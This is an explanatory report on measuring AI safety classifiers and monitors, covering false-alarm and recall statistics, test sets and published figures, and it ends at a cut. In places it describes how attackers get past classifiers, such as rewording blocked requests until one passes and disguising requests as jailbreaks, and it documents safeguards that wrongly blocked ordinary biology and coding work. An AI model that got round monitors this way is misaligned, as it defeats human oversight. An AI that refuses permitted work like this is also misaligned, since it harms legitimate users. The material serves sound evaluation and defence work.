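Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model's safeguards blocked significantly fewer sessions than Fable 5's on defensive coding tasks, such as patching known vulnerabilities. Anthropic measured recall separately on harmful cybersecurity examples. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on these examples and resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's. Fable 5.1 therefore blocked less legitimate work without a measurable loss of protection, although scores at the top of the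 scale can hide small differences.

The safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, blocked even less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's. But they missed some harmful requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which Anthropic tries to block because attackers often lack the source code. The block rates for defensive coding do not show that Sonnet 5's safeguards had this gap and Fable 5.1's did not.

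### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said it had "improved" its safeguards, meaning that users would be less likely to trigger them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This helps people who were being interrupted, but the activation rate can fall for several reasons, some of which leave more harm undetected.

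The table shows four changes that could follow the original 5,090 flags. In each case the provider still has a million sessions, 100 of them harmful.

| What changed | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90 | 5,000 | 5,090 |
| Retraining improved the classifier | 90 | 2,450 | 2,540 |
| The provider raised the threshold | 80 | 2,460 | 2,540 |
| Users with frequent false alarms left and others replaced them | 90 | 2,450 | 2,540 |
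| Attackers learned to avoid the classifier | 10 | 5,000 | 5,010 |

Each of the first three changes halves the number of flags, so the provider can't tell from the total which one occurred. A retrained classifier may be better at distinguishing a biology student from someone building a weapon. Raising the threshold also spares harmless users, but it lets ten more harmful sessions through. If biologists stop using the model and accountants take their place, the rate falls even though the classifier is as likely as before to interrupt a biologist.

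A classifier's precision can improve even as it misses more harm. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure (2025)* analyses systems that flag a person once enough suspicious signs accumulate. Requiring more signs reduces false alarms, but it also causes the system to miss a larger share of the real targets. In the comparison above, raising classifier A's threshold from medium to high increases precision from 1.8% to 6.5%, but it also increases the number of harmful sessions missed from 10 to 30.

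A provider may also change the rules and retrain the classifier at the same time. Anthropic did both in its August 2026 biology update, so it's unclear how much of the 85% reduction in fallbacks came from the new rules and how much from a better classifier. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish a recall figure.

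When attackers learn to avoid the classifier, recall falls from 90% to 10%, but the number of flags falls by only 80, or 1.6%. This is the most dangerous change in the table and the hardest to see, because the drop in flags is about the size of normal chance variation.

Attackers can find wording that gets past a classifier by trial and error. According to Anthropic's help pages, if a user turns off automatic model switching, a blocked request to Fable 5 pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again. A nurse can use this to rephrase a harmless question, and an attacker can use it to test different wordings. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks of this kind. Repeated attempts can raise the activation rate while attackers are still failing, so a later fall might mean that they gave up or that they succeeded.

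A rise in the activation rate can be just as hard to interpret, because a safeguard's design affects how broadly it has to trigger. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it initially hid its safeguard on frontier AI development because users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust. A hidden one, Anthropic said, could be narrower and have very few false positives. Making such a safeguard visible could therefore mean blocking more broadly and raise the rate, even if users' requests stayed the same.

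A provider can separate some of these causes by running the old and new versions of a classifier on the same stored sessions. Any difference in what they flag must come from the classifier. Running the old version on sessions from before and after the change shows how much the traffic has shifted. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and false positives, so it could make these comparisons for recent changes. Outsiders can't make them, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

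When measured violations rise suddenly at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues label the same posts again and send those that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting that violations have increased. A provider could similarly review the sessions that only one version of its classifier flagged. This would reveal harmful sessions that the new version had stopped catching, but not those that both versions missed.

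## False alarms and the people they fall on

Someone who reviews flagged sessions needs to know the classifier's precision, which is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) for recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*. If 0.1% of sessions are harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful sessions in a million. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless sessions, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%, so reviewers read about 12 flagged sessions for each harmful one they find.

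Rewriting the formula as odds makes it clearer what would help:

harmful flags / harmless flags = (*r* / *f*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

Before the classifier runs, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, 90% / 1% = 90, which brings them to about 1 to 11. For half of all flags to be correct, a flag would have to multiply the odds by 999. Perfect recall would raise the multiplier only from 90 to 100, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from a lower false-positive rate. At 90% recall, that rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

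A user with a harmless question cares instead about how often the classifier will interrupt her, which depends on the false-positive rate for requests like hers. If harmful sessions became ten times as common, precision would rise from 8% to 48%, but the classifier would interrupt her just as often.

### How one company cut its false alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool AI, which makes AI tools for schools, dealt with a large number of false alarms. The company uses language models as "evaluators" to check its products' responses after users have received them. Each evaluator checks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, stating something false or breaking off mid-sentence. Flags go to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. A separate system moderates conversations in real time.

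Over six months, the evaluators reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second language model re-examined every failure and did not confirm 94% of them. The second model could also be wrong, so the 94% measures disagreement, not the true error rate. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to spend time confirming that the products had not become worse.

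The team made three changes to 21 evaluators. First, 16 of them now judge a response up to three, four or five times and flag it only if every run fails it. They stop at the first pass, which saves computing. If runs are independent and each wrongly fails a good response half the time, all five fail it only 3% of the time. But the rule also misses more bad responses. If each run detects a bad response 90% of the time, all five detect it only 59% of the time. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects are probably smaller in practice.

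Second, the team chose the judging model separately for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at many judgments of tone and teaching, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was better at checking mathematics and structure.

Third, the team softened the rubrics, the written instructions that define a failure. The evaluator for sycophancy, or unearned praise, used to fail any response with at least three praising phrases close together. This rule also failed good feedback that praised a student's work in detail and then corrected it. Under the new rubric, a response fails only if the problem is unambiguous and dominates the response.

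Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new evaluators on 2,482 synthetic test cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Two evaluators, one for shallow reasoning and one for AI-sounding writing, raised 61% of the original flags. After the changes, they raised four flags in total.

A team can always reduce false alarms by making its evaluators flag almost nothing. To check that this had not happened, Rohlfs and colleagues built a separate set of 570 egregious failures, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator, and had people review every case. Commercial models refused to write realistic examples involving self-harm or abuse, so the team wrote those itself with help from an open model. Individual evaluators caught between 73% and 100% of their egregious cases before the changes, and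 all 21 caught 100% afterwards.

Recall on these cases improved partly because the team also gave nine evaluators stricter wording for the failures it cared about most. The mathematics evaluator, which had caught only 73% of its egregious cases, now caught all of them, and its flags on the main test set rose from eight to ten.

The new evaluators' true catch rate may be lower than the measured 100%. At the 95% confidence level, catching 12 out of 12 cases is consistent with a true rate as low as 73.5%, and catching 79 out of 79 with a rate as low as 95.4%. The cases were also deliberately unambiguous, so they don't measure how many borderline failures the evaluators miss.

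The precision figures have weaknesses too. The team measured the final evaluators on the same cases it had used to choose them, which tends to inflate precision. It checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but read all the new ones by hand. The article is also inconsistent about 20 of the new flags, which concern incomplete responses. They are false alarms in the main text but true positives in the caption of a results table. Only the first reading fits the total of 43 correct flags, because malformed and truncated responses already account for 30 of them. These problems could not plausibly account for the drop from 3,978 false alarms to 45, but precision on new cases may well be lower than 49%.

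### From quality monitoring to misuse

The same arithmetic of rare events applies to a misuse classifier, and severe cases still need separate testing whenever the false alarm rate falls. Requiring every run to agree before flagging a case is less suitable for misuse. Rohlfs and colleagues say it would be inappropriate for front-line moderation, because a single lenient verdict lets a case through. Someone seeking help with a weapon can also keep rewording a request until one run passes it, a problem MagicSchool's evaluators don't face because nobody writes a chatbot's responses to fool them.

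Precision also depends on how common failures are, and MagicSchool's test set consists of edge cases. If failures were ten times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 49% to about 9%. Ordinary responses are probably easier to judge than edge cases, which would offset some of that fall.

False alarms and misses also have different consequences in the two systems. At MagicSchool, a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a miss usually means that a weak lesson plan goes unnoticed, although some evaluators cover student safety. On Fable 5, a false alarm interrupts a user, and a miss could help someone build a weapon. MagicSchool chose to make most of its evaluators flag less. Anthropic made the opposite choice for Fable 5, putting robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner.

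### What an average hides

Suppose 3% of sessions trigger a classifier 90% of the time, and the other 97% trigger it 1.3% of the time. The average is

3% × 90% + 97% × 1.3% ≈ 4%.

The small group accounts for 3% of sessions and 68% of triggers. A user in that group who opens ten sessions a week can expect nine interruptions, while a user outside it can expect one in about 77 sessions. If the provider halved the trigger rate for the large group, the average would fall to 3.3%, but the small group would be interrupted just as often.

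Fable 5's launch average of less than 5% could hide a similar split. The "hello!" bug report came from Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, who said the same thing happened in essentially every session on his account. According to *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells automated code review, Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to text that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends with every request. This text included the names of his connected data sources, and one name contained "Global Burden of Disease". If he was right, he could not have prevented the fallback by changing what he typed.

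A small test from June 2026, seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how much the false-alarm rate varied by subject. The test ran Fable 5 through Claude Code on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
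| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the questions were not the problem. The overall rate of 36% means little, since it depends on how many biology questions the tester chose to include. The contrast between subjects is far too large to be chance, but the gap between high-school biology and virology could be, because with 15 questions each, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Nobody has reviewed the test, and it describes the classifiers at only one moment. Rerunning the questions after each update would be an easy way to track changes.

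### Biology on Fable 5

Anthropic says it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. It argues that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The broad block let people in other fields use Fable 5 in the meantime, and Anthropic judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

The blocks set biologists back less than their number suggests if the alternative was a delayed launch. With a delay, biologists would have been using an Opus model, which is also what a fallback gave them. But a fallback can interrupt work as well as weaken an answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints that harmless requests had stopped sessions in the middle of a task. In seconds0's test, a block returned an error message instead of an answer,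 which could halt a larger job if one of several cooperating agents received it. Someone who had stayed on Opus would have avoided these failures.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible filters sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic had the right to use them and was consistent in doing so. Anthropic's argument also depends on the broad blocking being temporary. Anthropic loosened the classifier after about two months, which fits the "weeks or months" it had hoped to save, but it did so for only some of the people affected.

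The August update helped patients, students and clinicians, but dual-use requests still fall back. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Professionals in those fields need vetted access to a Mythos model instead, and in September Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations.

Anthropic has made two different claims about the size of the August improvement. At the time, it said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the safeguards fire 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks came from elementary questions and 300 from research. An 85% cut in the first group alone leaves 105 + 300 = 405 fallbacks, a total reduction of about 60%.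 If research requests kept falling back as often as before, the total could fall by 85% only if research made up at most 15% of the original fallbacks.

Anthropic describes the cybersecurity improvement for Fable 5.1 as 60% fewer false positives in one place and around 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session in another. It attributes part of the change to a new policy that allows users to look for software vulnerabilities, so, as with the biology update, it's unclear how much came from a better classifier.

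### A small share of traffic, a smaller share of organisations

The effects of Anthropic's original safeguard on frontier AI development were expected to be even more concentrated. The first version of the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations."

The effect on those organisations would depend on how much they use the model. Suppose they make up 0.1% of organisations and account for all the affected traffic. If they also produce 0.1% of total traffic, the safeguard affects 30% of their traffic, but if they produce 3% of the total, it affects only 1% of theirs. In either case, most customers would never encounter it, and the 0.03% mainly reflects how few customers build large models.

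The estimate also leaves out how many of those interventions would be mistakes. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov objects that it measures how often the safeguard fires, "not how often it fires on the wrong person." Because the original safeguard weakened answers without telling the user, someone affected by mistake might have blamed her own prompt, and she could not have complained about a flag she didn't know existed. Anthropic later called the hidden design "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison also quotes. The revised system card no longer gives an estimate of the traffic affected.

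### What fallbacks do to benchmark scores

Benchmarks measure something that activation rates can't, which is how much worse the answers become. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives the results:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
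|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (a broad mix of tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The two methods differ by about 0.2 percentage points on the broad index but by almost 38 on the science test, where Fable 5 drops from second place to 94th. That gap consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. A scientist using Anthropic's apps, where fallback is automatic, would therefore have had a good answer to most of the test questions, while one whose own program had no fallback set up would have had no answer to more than a third of them.

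Falling back to a weaker model hurts users more when that model can't do the task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long autonomous agent tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself. On tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The diverted tasks were different, and many were scientific, so the gap of about five points may partly reflect their difficulty. A fair comparison would run the diverted tasks on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, but outside testers had no access to it.

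Frequent fallbacks don't always lower a score by much. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 still scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on almost all the coding tests.

The scoring rule can affect a model's score more than the fallback does. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero for every task in which a safeguard intervened. Fable 5 scored 17.1%, compared with 26.9% for Opus 5, the model it now falls back to for biology. Opus 5 is also newer, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the safeguards.

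### Which breakdowns to publish

A provider that wants to show which users get the false alarms should publish activation rates by product and by field. Anthropic labels each blocked API request by category, so developers can already count some of these blocks themselves. To calculate a rate for biology, however, the provider also needs the total number of biology sessions, including those that weren't blocked. It can estimate that total by sorting a random sample of all traffic by topic.

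False alarm rates by language would show whether a classifier works worse for people who write in other languages or in English as a second language. Few developers check this. Rohlfs and colleagues did not, but they warn that their evaluators for readability and writing style might penalise learners of English. Rates by session length would separate people who ask one question from programmers whose agents send hundreds of requests.

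The provider should also report how often the same people are interrupted. In the second section's example, 4,000 users received 8,000 flags, an average of two each. Perhaps every user received two, or perhaps 3,900 received one each and the other 100 received 41 each. In the second case, the 3,900 would be mildly annoyed, and many of the 100 would probably stop using the product. A provider could publish the number of users with one flag, two to five flags and more than five, along with the share of sessions that triggered the classifier for the most affected 1% of users.

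These breakdowns work best in combination. A coding tool could have a low false-alarm rate overall but a very high one for the biologists who use it to analyse data. Providers need to merge very small groups to protect privacy, and may reasonably withhold details that would help attackers find weak spots.

### Estimating false alarms from reviews and appeals

All of these rates count both correct and incorrect flags. A provider can estimate how many are wrong by having people judge a random sample. In the running example, the classifier raised 5,090 flags, of which 90 were correct. If reviewers read 500 of those flags at random and find nine harmful sessions, they would estimate precision at 1.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8% to 3.4%.

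Although that range for precision is wide, the number of false alarms must be between about 4,920 and 5,050. Dividing by the million sessions, nearly all of which are harmless, gives a false-positive rate of 0.49% to 0.51%. The provider can calculate this rate without reviewing any unflagged sessions.

The sample has to be random. If reviewers start with the flags that look most serious, as they should when trying to catch attackers, the sessions they read will contain more real harm than the rest. To compare fields or products, the provider can review 100 flags from each and weight the results by how many flags each produced.

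Reviewers also make mistakes, and when nearly every flag is a false alarm, even a small error rate can distort the precision estimate. If reviewers judge every harmful session correctly but mistake 2% of the harmless ones for harmful, they will estimate precision at 3.7%, twice the true value. Having a second person check every session marked harmful would remove many of these errors and take little work, because so few sessions are marked harmful. Reviewers, like classifiers, can judge a request's topic much more reliably than its intent.

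Some providers may not be able to read what their classifiers flag. Anthropic plans to introduce a system for businesses in which customers keep their data on their own infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. Anthropic's estimates would leave out those customers unless they reported what they found.

Appeals, in which users contest a flag, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Each appeal that reviewers uphold is a confirmed false alarm, so the number upheld is a minimum for the number of false alarms. But the share of appeals upheld does not estimate the share of flags that were wrong, because people with a legitimate purpose are more likely to appeal.

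Appeals can also give a misleading picture of who false alarms affect. Suppose professionals receive 1,000 false alarms and appeal 10% of them, while casual users receive 4,000 and appeal 0.5%. Reviewers would uphold 100 appeals from professionals and 20 from casual users, so professionals would account for 83% of the upheld appeals but only 20% of the false alarms.

The random sample can correct for differences in how often groups of users appeal. If reviewers find that 10% of the false alarms on professionals led to an appeal, then 100 upheld appeals from professionals correspond to about 1,000 false alarms. The provider can estimate the number for casual users in the same way, but it needs a large sample because so few of them appeal.

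Even a few appeals can help a provider find the cause of an error. A random sample of flags from all of Fable 5's traffic would probably have contained none of Famulare's sessions. His bug report pointed to a specific cause, the names of connected data sources. Engineers could test this cause, and it might affect anyone with a similar setup.

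## Detection measured on labelled test sets

Reviewing flagged sessions shows how many flags are wrong, but it can't show how many harmful sessions the classifier missed. The most direct way to measure recall is to run the classifier on a labelled test set, a collection of examples that people have already classified. Recall on real misuse may be very different if the examples don't resemble what real attackers write.

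### Building the set

Tuzhykov built a test set called SITO to evaluate Tuteliq Detect, the commercial message-screening service. It contains 2,332 short messages and conversations in six categories, including payment fraud, romance scams and bullying. Of the 2,332 items, 1,179 are harmful and 1,153 are harmless. Language models wrote all of them, following detailed instructions.

The harmful cases need to vary as real ones do. The instructions for each case specified the type of scam or abuse, the speaker, the channel and whether the harm was overt or subtle. Without such instructions, a language model might write a hundred versions of the same obvious scam, and a classifier that recognised only that scam would have perfect recall.

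Most of the harmless cases in a test set should resemble harmful ones. If the harmless cases were all recipes and weather reports, a classifier that flagged every mention of a bank would appear to raise no false alarms. SITO includes 624 legitimate messages on the same topics as the harmful ones, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning. Another 171 keep most of the wording of a harmful message but remove what makes it harmful, such as the request for money. Only 99 are unrelated everyday messages. This mix helps expose weaknesses, but a developer who wants to predict false alarms in ordinary use also needs a sample of ordinary traffic.

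Someone has to decide what counts as harmful. Tuzhykov counted text as harmful if a moderator should be alerted to it. A victim's description of a scam in progress therefore counts as harmful, because someone could still step in, while a description of a scam that is over counts as harmless. A platform that wants alerts about both would need different labels and would get different error rates from the same classifier.

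To check the labels, Tuzhykov had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge every case without seeing its label. Among the cases that were supposed to have lost their harmful element, the model still judged 38 of the 71 written by Gemini to be harmful, compared with 4 of the 90 written by Claude. Tuzhykov had the faulty cases rewritten and later removed 68 cases from the whole set, mostly because they were unrealistic or ambiguous.

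In the final set, the judge agreed with 96.7% of the labels. Researchers often report such agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

About half the cases are harmful, so two labellers guessing at random would agree about half the time. Kappa is therefore about (0.967 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement. However, removing ambiguous cases raises agreement, and Tuzhykov was the only human labeller, so the figure doesn't show how often two experienced moderators would disagree.

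### How many cases are enough

On English messages about payment fraud, Tuteliq Detect flagged 84.9% of about 120 harmful cases (95% confidence interval 77.4% to 90.2%). It flagged none of the harmless cases, but there were fewer than 120 of them, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%.

If 1% of a platform's messages were payment fraud, every flag would be correct at a false-positive rate of zero, but only about one in five would be correct at a rate of 3.2%. By the same statistical method, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,800 harmless cases with no false alarms. Developers can collect that many from ordinary conversations, but realistic harmful cases take far more work, especially in fields such as biology where experts have to check each one.

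These intervals also assume that the cases are independent. Twenty rewordings of one scam provide less information about a classifier than twenty different scams do, so the intervals are too narrow when many cases share a source.

### What accuracy hides

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, is a poor measure when harm is rare. In the running example, the classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful sessions and gets 99.5% of the million sessions right, but a classifier that never flags anything would get 99.99% right.

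Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases avoid this problem, but accuracy still doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, took about 200 examples from each of seven public test sets, roughly half of them harmful, and had language models flag or pass each one. Four of the models show how different the errors can be:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
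|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma are only two points apart in accuracy. At the same error rates, on the example's million sessions, GPT-4.1 mini would miss 25 harmful sessions and raise 57,000 false alarms, while Gemma would miss about eight and raise 272,000. Llama has the lowest accuracy of the four, but it misses far less harm than OLMo because it flags almost everything.

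Some of these differences come from how Hu asked the question. The models answered "A" to flag a case and "B" to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters for four models on three of the test sets, the model's main type of error changed from false alarms to misses, or the reverse, in four of the 12 combinations. All four of those combinations involved Gemma or OLMo, which apparently tended to choose one answer position regardless of the content.

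Hu also tested four models built specifically as safety classifiers. All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful cases and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and many of its misses fell outside that policy. The 50.2% miss rate matters to a customer who needs broader coverage, but it doesn't show that ShieldGemma performs badly within its policy.

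### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A fair comparison of two classifiers holds them to the same false-positive rate, such as 1%. For each classifier, a tester finds the score threshold that no more than 1% of harmless cases exceed, then calculates the share of harmful cases that score above it. This share is the classifier's recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

The limit should be close to what the provider could accept in practice. At 1%, the provider in the example would get about 10,000 false alarms per million sessions. Cunningham and colleagues held their exchange classifier to 0.1%, which would produce about 1,000.

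A few wrong labels can badly distort measured recall when the limit on false positives is strict. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases labelled harmless, but 20 of them are really harmful. At a 1% limit, the classifier may flag only ten of the 1,000. A perfect classifier would score the 20 mislabelled cases as highly as the other harmful ones, so it would reach the limit after flagging half of them, and its measured recall would be about 50%. Testers should therefore recheck the highest-scoring cases labelled harmless before trusting the result.

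Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that the limit can reverse a comparison. They tested whether language models classify content better when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. One of the models was Llama-3-8B, which they trained further to recognise unsafe prompts and responses. Its score for each case was the probability it gave to the answer "Unsafe" over "Safe". Averaged over nine safety tests, the results were:

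| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 77% | 80.6% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would turn reasoning on. At the 1% limit, the classifier would then catch about 14 of every 100 harmful cases instead of 40.

The accuracy figures use the default threshold, a probability of 50%. With reasoning, the model caught 76.9% of harmful cases at this threshold but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. Reducing that false alarm rate to 1% was difficult because reasoning made the model extremely confident, even when it was wrong. For one harmless message, an untrained version of the model put the probability of "Unsafe" at 9% before reasoning and 99% afterwards. A threshold high enough to exclude errors like this also misses most of the harmful cases.

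Reasoning before answering often lowered recall, but not always. Qwen2.5-32B, without any extra training, had 36% recall at the 1% limit when it answered directly and 24% when it reasoned first. But on one test of whether answers about COVID-19 matched their sources, another model's recall rose from 26.6% to 70.6% with reasoning. The gap between the two methods tended to shrink at limits of 3% and 5%. A developer therefore has to test both methods at the limit it plans to use.

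Averaging the two scores may offer a compromise. For Qwen2.5-32B on the safety tests, the average was slightly more accurate than either method alone and reached 33% recall at the 1% limit. Averaging takes more compute because the model must be run both ways.

Chegini and colleagues also asked a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This worked much worse than reading the probability directly, and on several tests recall at the 1% false-positive limit fell to zero. Models tend to give the same few numbers. If 3% of harmless cases receive a score of 95 and no case scores higher, the only way to keep false positives below 1% is to flag nothing.

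### Tests by outsiders

Most companies test their own classifiers, so independent results are valuable. Tuzhykov ran SITO on Tuteliq Detect in October 2026 and counted a case as flagged if the service recommended any action, such as moderator review. The table shows the results for English. Its last three columns give cautious estimates of precision if 1%, 5% or 10% of messages were harmful, using the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper limit for the false-positive rate.

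| Category | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 55.7% | 72.7% |
| Money-mule recruitment | 94.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 61.8% |
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 32.1% | 49.9% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 73.4% |
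| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 11.9% | 41.4% | 59.9% |

The service detected 88.6% of harmful messages in English, 92.6% of those originally written in Ukrainian and 97.9% of those in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, although the Surzhyk group had only 95 cases. It did about equally well on 238 English messages and their Ukrainian translations. The false-positive rate was higher for original Ukrainian messages (4.3%) than for English ones (1.3%), but that was due to only seven false alarms.

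The service's detection rate varied more by speaker than by language. It detected 95.1% of messages from perpetrators and 89.9% of those from current victims, but only 63.6% of reports by third parties, such as a pupil telling someone that a classmate is being bullied. The main test did not use the service's optional settings for reports of harm, but a platform that relies on the default setting could miss many warnings from bystanders.

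The gambling results show why a test should cover the whole system. The risk scores perfectly separated the harmful English cases from the harmless ones, yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. The problem was therefore in how the service turned scores into actions, and a better classifier would not fix it.

The evaluation was not fully independent of the vendor. Tuteliq provided free access to the service and engaged the company that commissioned and funded the evaluation. According to Tuzhykov, Tuteliq could correct factual errors in the manuscript but had no control over the conclusions.

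Researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared several vendors' products in early 2025. Their paper, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, describes a test set called BELLS, which has 990 direct prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions of such prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. The researchers ran specialised detectors on these prompts and also asked general-purpose language models whether each prompt was harmful.

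The general-purpose models did better than the specialised products. Two of those products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware. Some detectors flagged a request for a bomb recipe only when it came inside a jailbreak, and they also flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe in the same format, apparently because they had learned to recognise the format instead of the harm.

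The comparison was somewhat unfair to products designed only to detect jailbreaks, because the researchers also tested them on direct requests. Vendors may also have set high thresholds to avoid annoying customers, and the researchers did not compare the detectors at the same false-positive rate. They ranked the systems by a score that gives 25% weight to recall on direct harmful prompts, 25% to recall on harmful jailbreaks and 50% to avoiding false alarms on direct harmless prompts. A detector that flags everything and one that flags nothing would both get half the maximum score. The hot chocolate error would not affect the score, because the score leaves out harmless prompts written as jailbreaks.

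BELLS does not cover the classifiers that AI companies use on their own models. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers came out during testing, but the researchers had no access to them.

### OpenAI's figures for its biology monitors

OpenAI published test results for both stages of ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards in July 2025:

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
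| Fast classifier | Any biology content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous or high-risk dual-use biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The two rows come from different tests. OpenAI tested the fast classifier on examples that resembled ordinary traffic, with labels generated by software. It tested the reasoning monitor on difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, and biology experts labelled them by hand. The monitor would therefore probably catch more than 83.8% of the dangerous requests in ordinary traffic.

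Multiplying the two recall figures gives about 80%, but this is only a rough guide to how much dangerous content the whole system catches, because the 96% refers to biology in general. The fast classifier may recognise dangerous requests more or less easily than homework questions.

The precision figures depend on what share of the test cases were harmful. The monitor's recall and precision imply that it flagged 46% of the harmless cases if half of its test cases were harmful, but only 5% if a tenth were. A published false-positive rate would give this percentage directly.

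The protection offered by a recall of 83.8% also depends on how many answers an attacker needs. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer of defence, because someone building a weapon would probably need repeated help. If the monitor missed each dangerous answer independently 16.2% of the time, an attacker who needed five answers would get all five about once in 9,000 attempts. But misses are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that works for the first question may well work for the other four. In that case, the attacker's chance is closer to one in six.

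The 2025 figures are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in both biology and cybersecurity and has adapted the safeguards to each, so the ChatGPT agent results may not apply to them.

Tests of the main model's refusals can't replace tests of the classifier. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to difficult requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. These results measure the model's answers, so a separate classifier monitoring it could perform much better or worse than they suggest.

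Reporting both kinds of error is also important for refusals. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the share of dangerous biology questions that models refused ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. A model that refused every biology question would score 100% on that measure, so SecureBio also tests for unnecessary refusals.

### Where test cases differ from real misuse

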